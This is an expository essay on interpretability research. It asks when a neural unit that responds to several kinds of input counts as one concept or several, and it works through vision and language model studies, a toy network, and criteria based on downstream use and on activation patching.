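# When a disjunctive internal representation counts as one concept and when it counts as several

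## What a disjunctive representation is, and why its triggers do not settle the count

A disjunctive representation is an internal state that occurs when any one of several conditions holds. The simplest case is a neural network unit that activates for "A or B", where A and B are its disjuncts. Such units are common, and each could stand for one concept with two kinds of instance or for two concepts that share the unit. Which of these is true matters for finding human concepts inside a model and for identifying its goals, because both tasks depend on a list of what the model represents.

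A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer. In many networks, a function called ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network encodes, and they usually look for it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is one such direction, so early researchers studied what each neuron responded to.

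### Two units in a vision model

The question took its present form in *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The network's training set, ImageNet, includes more than a hundred kinds of dog, and the network has many neurons for dog parts. Some of them respond to dog heads whichever way the head faces. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds them. Over three layers it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and at each step each pathway inhibits the other. Then the pathways join, in neurons that respond to either case. The authors call this "unioning over cases". It surprised them, because the network could have looked for a loose jumble of eyes, fur and snout and ignored direction altogether. (Some more direct connections do bypass the two pathways.)

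Another neuron in the same network, 4e:55 (number 55 in layer mixed4e), responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, whereas they call the dog-head unit a single detector that is invariant to pose.

The dog-head unit and 4e:55 both respond to "A or B", so treating them differently needs a justification. The glossary of *Zoom In* treats polysemantic units as a special case of "multifaceted" ones, a class that also includes "real" multifaceted units such as the dog head. The distinction therefore depends entirely on the words "unrelated" and "real". *Zoom In* supports its reading of 4e:55 with images optimised to excite the unit, which showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property common to all of these. This is good evidence against a hidden visual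 resemblance between cats and cars. But the dog-head unit does not rest on a resemblance either, at least along its main route, where the network keeps left and right separate for three layers before adding them together. Much of the remaining difference is that English has a phrase for "dog head" and none for "cat face, cat leg or car front".

The same pattern appears in a single worked example that uses learned features instead of single neurons. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the same network with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. He found one feature for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both feed an animal-face feature in the next layer, which feeds features for fluffy white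 dogs and for dog legs.

### Superposition, and what it leaves open

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through a case in which a single number stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. A positive value means that the first feature is present, a negative value means that the second is, and a later ReLU unit can pick out either. The scheme fails only when both features occur at once and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently with probability p, the ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rare.

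Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One layer has a dedicated car neuron, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two.

Superposition explains how features can share neurons, but it does not tell us how many features there are, because the claim that a network holds more features than neurons already depends on a count of the features. Current definitions have the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic if "two distinct concepts" both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations influence the behaviour associated with both. The dog-head unit may well qualify if "dog head facing left" and "dog head facing right" count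 as two concepts, but not if they count as the single concept "dog head". The survey defines a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and this definition fits "dog head" and "dog head facing left" equally well.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state itself, and its content, which is what the state carries information about. The word "feature" covers both. A disjunctive representation has one vehicle, and the dispute is over how many contents it has.

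### Longer lists of triggers

Collecting more of the inputs that activate a unit does not settle the count, because the number of entries on the list depends on who writes it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), where the neuron 4e:55 first appeared, describes it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (2020) lists cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. The 2017 article calls this neuron a strange mixture of ideas, but calls another neuron mostly coherent even though it responds to many different-looking kinds of ball.

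*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport". The paper classifies it as having one meaning, but acknowledges that one could count either two concepts or a single one, aviation. It classifies a neuron that responds to donuts and carrots as polysemantic, although "food" would cover both. Sometimes the task requires a disjunctive representation. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) points out that a neuron for the class "grocery store" has to fire for either rows of produce or a storefront.

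A neuron in a language model that fires for "bank" in the sense of a lender and for "bank" in the sense of a riverside seems to represent two concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) asked whether such neurons are tracking the word itself. They took 407 ambiguous words, paired sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither, and compared which neurons were active. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the active neurons overlapped more for the same word with two meanings than for two words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. In the small model GPT-2, 67.3% of the neurons that reliably picked out a word form responded about equally to its different senses.

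Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such neurons are not evidence of superposition. For the many neurons that behave this way, they are probably right, because triggers that count as two when sorted by meaning count as one when sorted by spelling. But their result shows only that spelling describes the triggers better, not that it gives the number of concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa themselves think these neurons probably carry a representation from before the model disambiguates the word, and the advantage of word form over meaning shrinks through the layers of GPT-2.

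An apparent common theme in a list of triggers can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent-looking patterns among the top examples for randomly chosen directions about as often as for trained neurons.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Better lists would not help anyway, and a very small network shows why. It has two inputs, a and b. Each is 0 or 1, and they are never both 1. Let a be a dog head facing left and b a dog head facing right, or let a be a cat face and b the front of a car; the arithmetic is the same. There are two hidden neurons, with no ReLU, so that negative values can stand:

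h = a + b

g = a − b

The neuron h is a disjunctive representation of "a or b". The sign of the neuron g distinguishes the two cases. Together, h and g determine both a and b, since (h + g)/2 equals a and (h − g)/2 equals b.

We can give this network two outputs and wire them in three ways. In the merged version, both outputs equal h. In the partly merged version, one output equals h and the other equals (h + g)/2. In the separated version, the outputs are (h + g)/2 and (h − g)/2.

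| Input | h | g | Merged: outputs | Partly merged: outputs | Separated: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b = 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The merged network responds the same way to a and b, the separated network always responds differently to them, and the partly merged network responds the same way at one output and differently at the other. There is only one column for h because h responds identically in all three, so a complete and accurate list of what activates h is also the same for each. If h stands for one concept in some of these networks and two in others, the list cannot be used to tell which.

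The column for g is also the same in all three versions, so every method that uses only hidden activations has the same difficulty. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, would recover a from the merged network, even though no output there depends on whether the input was a or b. A sparse autoencoder fitted to this layer would get identical data from all three versions, so its results could not justify different counts.

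Superposition is not involved either. In the plane of h and g, the input a lies along the direction (1, 1) and b along (1, −1), which are at right angles. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement, apart from a change of scale, to show that a neuron can respond to two features without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost.

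Elhage and colleagues write that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat+car" and "cat-car", which correspond to h and g, seem like mixtures of features. This is intuitive for cats and cars, but "left-facing dog head + right-facing dog head" is the same kind of sum, and Olah and colleagues treat it as a feature. Elhage and colleagues do not claim to have a rule that separates the cases. They consider defining a feature as any function of the input, as a property that people can understand, or as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under the first definition, a, b, h and g are all features, so the count means little. Elhage and colleagues lean towards the last definition but admit that it is slightly circular.

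Another approach is to split neurons by how the network constructs their responses, as *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does. It takes the 100 images that excite a neuron most, works out how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to each response, and clusters the images by those contributions. This split one neuron into "lipstick" and "boar", which seems a clear success, but the method assumes that each pure feature has its own circuit, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance (usually two). It would presumably also split the dog-head unit, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads arrive by separate pathways. In the small network, this approach cannot distinguish the versions, because everything up to the hidden layer is identical.

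A case from InceptionV1 shows how unstable the count can be in practice. Olah and colleagues had reported neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations, which suggested superposition. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to one of these neurons and found three main features: a detector for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double detector was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with heavier penalties on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger. This result fits Gorton's suspicion, but it would fit equally well if the penalty simply favoured one way of describing the same activations over another.

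### Two ways to miscount

Counting several concepts as one is a merging error, and counting one concept as several is a splitting error. If 4e:55 carries separate concepts of cats and cars, it is a merging error to label it as a detector for some vague cat-and-car quality. Someone who does so will expect the network to treat cats and cars alike in places where it does not. If the dog-head unit carries one concept, it is a splitting error to enter it twice in the inventory, once for each direction.

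Splitting a representation into several concepts can make a network harder to analyze, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Olah and colleagues note that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, an analyst in effect has 25 connections to consider. That work is unavoidable if the meanings are real, but if they are not, most of it is wasted, and treating the cases separately may hide the single rule that the network follows.

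Calling either of these an error requires a standard for the correct count, and there are four main candidates. First, the disjuncts might make up one concept if no later part of the network responds to the difference between them. Second, they might do so if their internal states are interchangeable, which researchers test by patching, or copying a state recorded on one input into the run on another. Third, they might do so if a common training signal shaped the response to every case. This idea has roots in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem" of why a state with two kinds of cause should mean only one of them. Fourth, they might do so if the cases belong to one human category, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads do.

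The remaining view is that the correct count depends on the investigator's purpose, so one investigator may rightly count one concept where another counts two. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) applies something like this view in its method for splitting neurons, which lets the user choose the level of separation.

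## One concept if the rest of the network uses the cases alike

The simplest reason to call the dog-head unit one concept is that nothing later in the network seems to need the direction the head faces. ImageNet has no category for left-facing dogs. On this view, cases belong to one concept if the representation's consumers, meaning any later parts of the network that use it, treat those cases the same way.

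This view is attractive because it ties the number of concepts to what the network does. Predicting a state's effects requires only the distinctions that another part of the network responds to. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", describes a family of approaches on which a state's content depends more on its normal effects than on its causes.

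### Jade

Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute about pain. Pain seems to be one kind of state, yet quite different physical states might produce it in humans, reptiles and (in the usual thought experiment) Martians. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) challenges this apparent unity by comparing pain to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of samples support the generalisation "jade is green", but all of them turn out to be jadeite. The samples are then no evidence that nephrite is green, so the apparent law about jade is really two laws, one well confirmed and the other untested.

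Kim says that jade is not projectible. A kind is projectible if observing some of its members gives us reason to expect the same of the next one. He argues that disjunctions cannot in general be projectible, because evidence would then be far too easy to get. For example, every green emerald is an instance of "everything that is an emerald or a ruby is green". If green emeralds could confirm that sentence, they would confirm that rubies are green.

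A description containing "or" can still support safe generalisation. Kim points out that we can describe emeralds as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds" and still generalise about them, because the two sorts are alike in the ways that matter. By his causal standard, things belong to one scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.

This is already close to the consumer view, and it suggests testing whether a rule learned from one kind of case holds for the others. Suppose an analyst looks at thousands of cat photographs and finds that whenever neuron 4e:55 fires, the network gives a cat label. That rule fails for photographs of cars. For the dog-head unit, a similar rule learned only from left-facing heads should also hold for right-facing ones.

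Kim further concludes that pain is not a scientific kind either. An instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, and those states differ between species. "Sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety" could be well confirmed in humans and still fail in Martians, whose wiring is different. This step does not carry over easily to neural networks. Human and Martian pains are different physical states in different bodies, whereas left-facing and right-facing dog heads produce the same activation in the same neuron, with the same outgoing weights, and only the causes of that activation differ. Kim's principle is usually used to argue against disjunctive kinds, but here it supports counting the representation as one concept, at least for that one neuron.

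### Overlapping causal powers

Kim grants that all samples of jade, whether jadeite or nephrite, share observable properties such as hardness and colour, which is how people know when to apply the word. Lenny Clapp's *Disjunctive Properties* (2001) bases a reply on such overlaps. On his account, a disjunctive property is legitimate when its disjuncts share causal powers, and those shared powers are the powers of the disjunctive property. *The Subset View of Realization*, a critical discussion that lists Clapp among the defenders of the underlying idea, describes it as the view that a physical property realises a mental one when the mental property's powers are a non-empty subset of the physical property's powers.

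Suppose A has powers 1, 2 and 3, and B has powers 2, 3 and 4. Then "A or B" has powers 2 and 3, so generalisations about those powers, but not about 1 or 4, hold for every instance. I think this improves on Kim, who writes as if a kind either supports inductions or doesn't.

 Kim is still right about evidence, however. Nobody can find out which powers two minerals share by testing only one of them.

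Overlap in causal powers is too weak a test for counting concepts, because almost any two things share some power. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both make 4e:55 fire. Overlap also doesn't sort things into groups. If A has powers 1 and 2, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 4, then B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C share no powers. Requiring the disjuncts to have exactly the same effects solves both problems, and the theory of computation has a precise version of that requirement.

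### When two histories are one state

The relation "has exactly the same effects as" puts everything into one group or another, with no overlaps and nothing left over. Mathematicians call such groups equivalence classes. In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode used them to work out how much a machine has to remember. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time and must accept the strings that belong to some set. Two strings x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z,

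xz belongs to the set exactly when yz does.

The strings 0, 11 and 0110 all belong to the set of strings with an even number of ones. Appending a continuation with an even number of ones keeps all three in the set, and appending one with an odd number takes all three out. No continuation separates them, so they share one state. The string 1 belongs to a different class, because the empty continuation separates it from 11, which is in the set while 1 is not. There are only two classes, so the smallest machine that recognizes the set has exactly two states. The state "even so far" is a disjunctive representation with infinitely many disjuncts, but there seems to be little reason to count it as more than one concept.

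A machine could wastefully test whether a string has an even number of ones by counting them modulo 4 and accepting at 0 or 2. A probe could tell these two physically different states apart, but every continuation of the string gives the same result from both, so they count as one under the Myhill-Nerode condition. If the task changes to accepting only strings whose number of ones is divisible by 4, they count as two, because the machine must now accept at 0 and reject at 2.

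Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, applies the same idea to random processes. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2).

A source might emit a 0 or a 1 with equal probability after a 0, and always emit a 0 after a 1. The pasts 0010 and 0100 give the same probabilities for the future because both end in 0, while 0101 gives different ones because it ends in 1. This process has two causal states, however long the record gets.

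Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so an analyst needs a tolerance, and the resulting groups can overlap. With a tolerance of 0.05, a past followed by a 1 with probability 0.54 matches pasts with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58, but those two do not match each other. The number of states then depends partly on the tolerance and on how the analyst handles such chains.

In decision processes, where an agent chooses actions and collects rewards, the rules for merging states can be strict or loose. The strict form of state abstraction merges two states if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each merged group. Looser forms merge states that share only a best action. Suppose a robot earns 10 by going left in one room and 2 by going left in another, earns nothing by going right in either, and stops after one move. The strict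 rule keeps the rooms apart, while the looser rule merges them because left is best in both. A component that only picks the direction needs just one state for both rooms, but a component that decides whether the trip is worth the battery it uses, valued at 5, needs two.

### The small network, and which consumers count

An image classifier reads its whole input at once, so consumers take over the role of continuations. For a chosen set of consumers, two hidden states are equivalent if every consumer in the set gives the same response to both. Here is how that sorts the three possible inputs in the three versions of the small network:

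| Network | First output alone | Second output alone | Both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | {a, b}, {neither} | {a, b}, {neither} | {a, b}, {neither} |
| Partly merged | {a, b}, {neither} | {a}, {b, neither} | {a}, {b}, {neither} |
| Separated | {a}, {b, neither} | {b}, {a, neither} | {a}, {b}, {neither} |

The criterion distinguishes the merged network from the other two, which no list of triggers could do, but it is easy to misapply. The neuron h equals 1 for both a and b, so its direct contribution to any consumer is the same in both cases. If that contribution were the only test, every disjunctive unit would count as one concept, including 4e:55. In the separated network, the outputs differ between a and b because they read g as well as h. Applying the criterion correctly therefore means comparing how a consumer responds to each case with its other inputs left in place.

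When only some consumers treat the cases alike, a single count for the whole network hides that grouping, because adding consumers can split a group but never join two. The last column is the same for the partly merged network and the separated one, although only the partly merged network has an output that responds to "a or b". It is better to give a count for each consumer. The partly merged network then has one concept at its first output and a distinction between a and b at its second. Clapp's account fits this case well, since "a or b" has a real causal power at the first output even though a has a further power of its own. The drawback is that we can no longer give a single number for how many concepts the network has.

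Every state in a classifier eventually feeds the same output layer, but this does not make them all one concept, because the layer can respond to them differently. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, lead to different labels.

Whether two cases count as alike still depends heavily on the choice of consumers. If only the final label counts, then any two photographs labelled "beagle" are in the same state, even if one shows a head and the other a tail. If every neuron in the next layer counts, to full precision, then hardly any two photographs are in the same state. Baker and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "actually used": influencing outward behaviour, and influencing other internal systems, such as a working memory whose contents the agent may never act on. They also describe a rat in a maze, for which the texture of the walls is irrelevant until the rat needs somewhere to climb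 out.

For language models, the Myhill-Nerode condition rules out treating two prompts as one state just because they lead to the same next word, since both may lead to "Austin" and still call for different text after it. Beyond that, an analyst has to say which consumers the count refers to. The count depends on this choice, but how the chosen consumers respond is a fact about the network.

### Sorting by use in practice

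Interpretability researchers already rely on use, mostly as evidence. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. One of them, "feature use", is that the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and use the detectors as one would expect. Another is based on how the network builds the detectors, so Olah and colleagues do not treat use as the definition of what a unit represents. They also accept that the arguments together cannot rule out that something else activates the neurons in rare cases.

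Use plays a larger part in attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew such graphs for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using an approximate copy of the model with 30 million learned features. They grouped features by hand into "supernodes" if the features had related meanings and played similar roles in the graph. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph runs from a Dallas group to a Texas group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to produce the answer.

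Lindsey and colleagues decided on the groups before testing them. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and left "say a capital" largely unaffected, as they had predicted from the graph. This is good evidence that the groups do different jobs, but weaker evidence that the members of a group all do the same job, because the team inhibited them together. The team also estimates that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

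Whether features belong together can depend on the prompt. In an example from the same team, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. When the task is to complete an acronym, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three features promote the same later features, so the team treats them as a unit. For a prompt about digital cameras, they might well belong in separate groups. The team also took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features that promote "during" count as several if grouped by what triggers them, but as one if grouped by the word they promote.

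Sorting by use can also separate features that share a subject. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping by giving a language model descriptions of the features and telling it to keep "say X" apart from "X", and "suppress X" apart from both. A feature for Texas and a feature that makes the model write "Texas" may well be active in many of the same texts, but they do different things. The pipeline recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals. Because it works from written descriptions, it can separate features by use only when the descriptions include the difference.

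Most automatic descriptions of features used to record only what triggers them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes features by the words they make more likely. These descriptions captured a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions of its triggers did, and combining the two worked best overall.

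In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each input word contributed to each neuron's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next word. They often found neurons with similar input profiles but opposite effects on the output, which would be grouped together if only their inputs were compared. To separate such neurons, they scored each pair by the harmonic mean of its input and output similarities, with negative values set to zero. A pair with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The result supports grouping neurons by how the network uses them, but it doesn't establish how many groups there are, because the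 researchers chose that number by hand.

Arora and colleagues also give a reason to look beyond a neuron's nearest consumers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted word was at an earlier word more than half of the time. An analyst who checked only a neuron's immediate effect at the position where it fires would miss much of what the network uses it for.

### Sorting by causes

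The main rival within interpretability looks in the other direction and splits a unit according to what activates it, as Dreyer and colleagues do with PURE. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, go a step further and rebuild the network so that the split becomes part of it. (A channel is a set of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in an image.)

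Hesse and colleagues' main example is channel 1660 in the image classifier ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. For each class, they averaged how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the response. The two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under their cut-off of 0.5, so they counted the channel as polysemantic. They then inserted a new layer with one copy of the channel for each concept, deleting from each copy the connections that mainly served the other concept. Both copies keep the connections that serve neither concept in particular, so the network subtracts a third copy containing only those connections to avoid counting them twice.

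The split worked. Across all the treated channels, the first copy averaged 114% of the original activation on images of its own concept and −9% on images of the other. For the second copy, the figures were 125% and −21%.

Clocks and cauliflowers are two concepts by either standard, since the network also gives them different labels. The two standards differ on the dog-head unit. A method that splits by upstream circuit would presumably divide it by direction. (Hesse and colleagues' test compares ImageNet classes, so it would miss this division unless someone first sorted the photographs by direction.) Sorting by use counts the unit as one concept, provided that later layers respond to both directions alike.

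The rebuilt network gives a reason to count concepts by how the rest of the network uses a unit when the question is what that unit contributes. Hesse and colleagues designed the new copies to add up to the old activation, so every later layer receives what it received before and the network's output doesn't change. This construction would also work on the dog-head unit, without changing how the rest of the network uses dog heads.

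Sorting by causes still better predicts when a unit will fire and what will happen if one pathway fails. The consumer view can accommodate this by counting concepts separately at each layer. Before the pathways join, the neurons that receive their output respond differently to left-facing and right-facing heads, so there are two concepts at that stage and one after the join.

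## One concept if the cases can be swapped without changing behaviour

Another way to test whether a network treats two cases alike is to swap them. Suppose the network is processing a right-facing dog head, and a researcher replaces its internal state with the one a left-facing head would have produced. If nothing later in the network changes, the two cases count as one concept by this criterion. The advantage of this test is that researchers can run an experiment instead of judging what the later parts of the network are doing.

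### Copying a state from one run to another

The technique is patching, and it needs two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source and records its state at some site, such as a layer or a few neurons. She then runs the network on the base, and when the computation reaches the same site she overwrites the state there with the recorded one. Everything after the site runs as usual. Finally, she compares the output with that of an untouched run on the base. If s(x) is the state at the site on input x, and N(x) is the output, then the two cases are interchangeable at that site when

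N(base, with s(source) written in) = N(base)

for every source from one case and every base from the other.

"Patching" can also mean setting a state to zero or adding noise to it. Copying a state from a real input is called an interchange intervention. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for it, that the patched component takes only values it would actually take.

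In the small network from the first section, the hidden neurons are h = a + b and g = a − b. Copying from an a-case into a b-case gives these results:

| State copied | Merged | Partly merged | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| h only | 2 of 2 outputs unchanged | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| h and g | 2 of 2 outputs unchanged | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Copying h alone replaces a 1 with a 1, so it changes nothing in any version. Copying h and g together gives the b-case the outputs of an a-case, and the effect of this differs across the three versions. The verdict therefore depends on where one swaps and, as with the consumer criterion, on which outputs one checks.

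A swap can also change nothing because the rest of the network doesn't use the site, as with g in the merged network. Copying from an input that belongs to neither case controls for this. In the merged network, copying h and g from the "neither" input changes both outputs from 1 to 0. The site therefore affects the outputs, so the lack of change when a and b are swapped is evidence that the network represents them as one concept.

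Real inputs differ in more than one respect. If the source shows a beagle facing left and the base a poodle facing right, copying a whole layer copies the breed along with the direction, and the label will change because of the breed. A photograph and its mirror image would make a much better pair. No such pair exists for a cat face and a car front, so the researcher has to decide what should stay the same. Mueller and colleagues remark that the choice of source input largely defines the task.

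### Stating what each swap should do

For any prediction more complicated than "no change", the researcher needs to write down what each swap should do. The usual way is to write a small algorithm with named variables, such as "is there a dog head?", and to make matching swaps in the algorithm and in the network. If the results always correspond, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define this with a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's values. For every input x and every state i that one might write in,

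τ(N run on x, with i written in) = A run on τ(x), with τ(i) written in.

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Trained networks rarely manage this perfectly, so researchers report a share, the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = (swaps whose outcome matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps tried).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons lie at an angle of 20 degrees to the inputs:

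H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. If H₁ stood for x₁, copying H₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would make the answer true. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. This is the only failure among the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 94% even though the hypothesis is wrong. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees gives one direction for x₁ and one for x₂, and all 16 swaps then succeed.

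Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for such directions automatically. It rotates the state with a matrix R, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those of the source, and rotates back:

new state = R⁻¹[P·R·s(source) + (1 − P)·R·s(base)]

Here P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, to make the outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in the search. She must also choose how many coordinates to swap, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

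Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and outputs whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. A state that represents "w equals x" is disjunctive because either two triangles or two circles can produce it. The search found directions for both equalities with an interchange accuracy of 100%. It also reached 100% in a fine-tuned language model, for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

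Although both scores were perfect, the entailment variable split into two representations, one for the identity of each word, while the equality variables did not split into representations of the objects. What looked like a single entailment relation was really a pair of words stored together. A perfect score for one variable therefore does not rule out several finer variables underneath it.

The merged version of the small network has a similar problem, because two different algorithms both get 100% interchange accuracy on it. The first has one variable, "a or b", which we locate at h and both outputs copy. The second stores a and b separately, at (h + g)/2 and (h − g)/2, and switches both outputs on if either is present. Every swap comes out right for the second algorithm provided that any output above zero counts as "on". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows more generally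 that several algorithms can fit one network. We therefore can't determine how many concepts there are from interchange accuracy alone, but we can determine here whether exchanging the two cases changes the chosen outputs.

### One concept in several languages

Words for the same thing in different languages are natural candidates for interchangeable disjuncts. If a language model has one concept of a book, the same internal state should represent "Buch", "livre" and "libro".

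Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this on Llama 2 7B with prompts that give five example translations and then a word to translate. In a typical pair, the source prompt translated "book" from German to Italian and the base prompt translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They first copied the state at the end of the source prompt into the base prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered with the Italian word for lemon, and after that with the Italian word for book. The output language therefore reaches this position at an earlier layer than the concept does, and the two can vary separately.

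They then copied the state at the word being translated instead, at every layer from a given one to the last. When the copying started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for book, even though the state came from a prompt to translate a German word into Italian.

That still leaves open whether the model keeps a separate version of "book" for each language, with a separate route from each version to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the "book" states from five language pairs, none of which was French to Chinese. They reasoned that an average of language-specific versions should be a muddle, but the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the languages held fixed brought no such gain, so the improvement seems to come from mixing languages. The pattern recurred in other models, including Mistral 7B and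 Llama 2 70B.

This is good evidence that the cases are interchangeable for translation, but not that the states are identical. Dumas and colleagues favour an account in which each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, much as h and g together carry "a or b" and which of the two it was. An output that depended on the language of the original word could still differ between the cases.

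Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, with 256 pairs of concepts. From early in training, patching in averaged states from other languages worked at least as well for most language pairs as the model's ordinary translation between the same two languages. But native speakers who read the outputs found that some of the improvement came from a change of meaning. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without patching, the model sometimes chose the avocado, and with patching it chose "attorney", the expected answer. Averaging over languages that use different words for the two removes the ambiguity, so the French state and the averaged one were not quite interchangeable. For the rarest concepts in French and Spanish, patching produced more errors than it prevented, which suggests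 that the shared representation is weaker there.

Successful swaps may also carry much less than they seem to. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took passages that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 16 instead of layer 15 raised the gain in overlap with the correct English text from 8.0 to 28.5 points. Copying a state from a completely different passage gave almost the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the state at that point was carrying little more than an instruction to write English.

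Content arrived one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a state from a different question stayed at about 26%, roughly chance. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. Their control casts less doubt on the result from Dumas and colleagues, since no general instruction could make a model produce the Chinese word for "book" in particular. It matters more for tests where the predicted result is no change. Before layer 15, every swap in the translation experiment had almost no effect, so any two passages would have passed as interchangeable.

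### One word in two contexts

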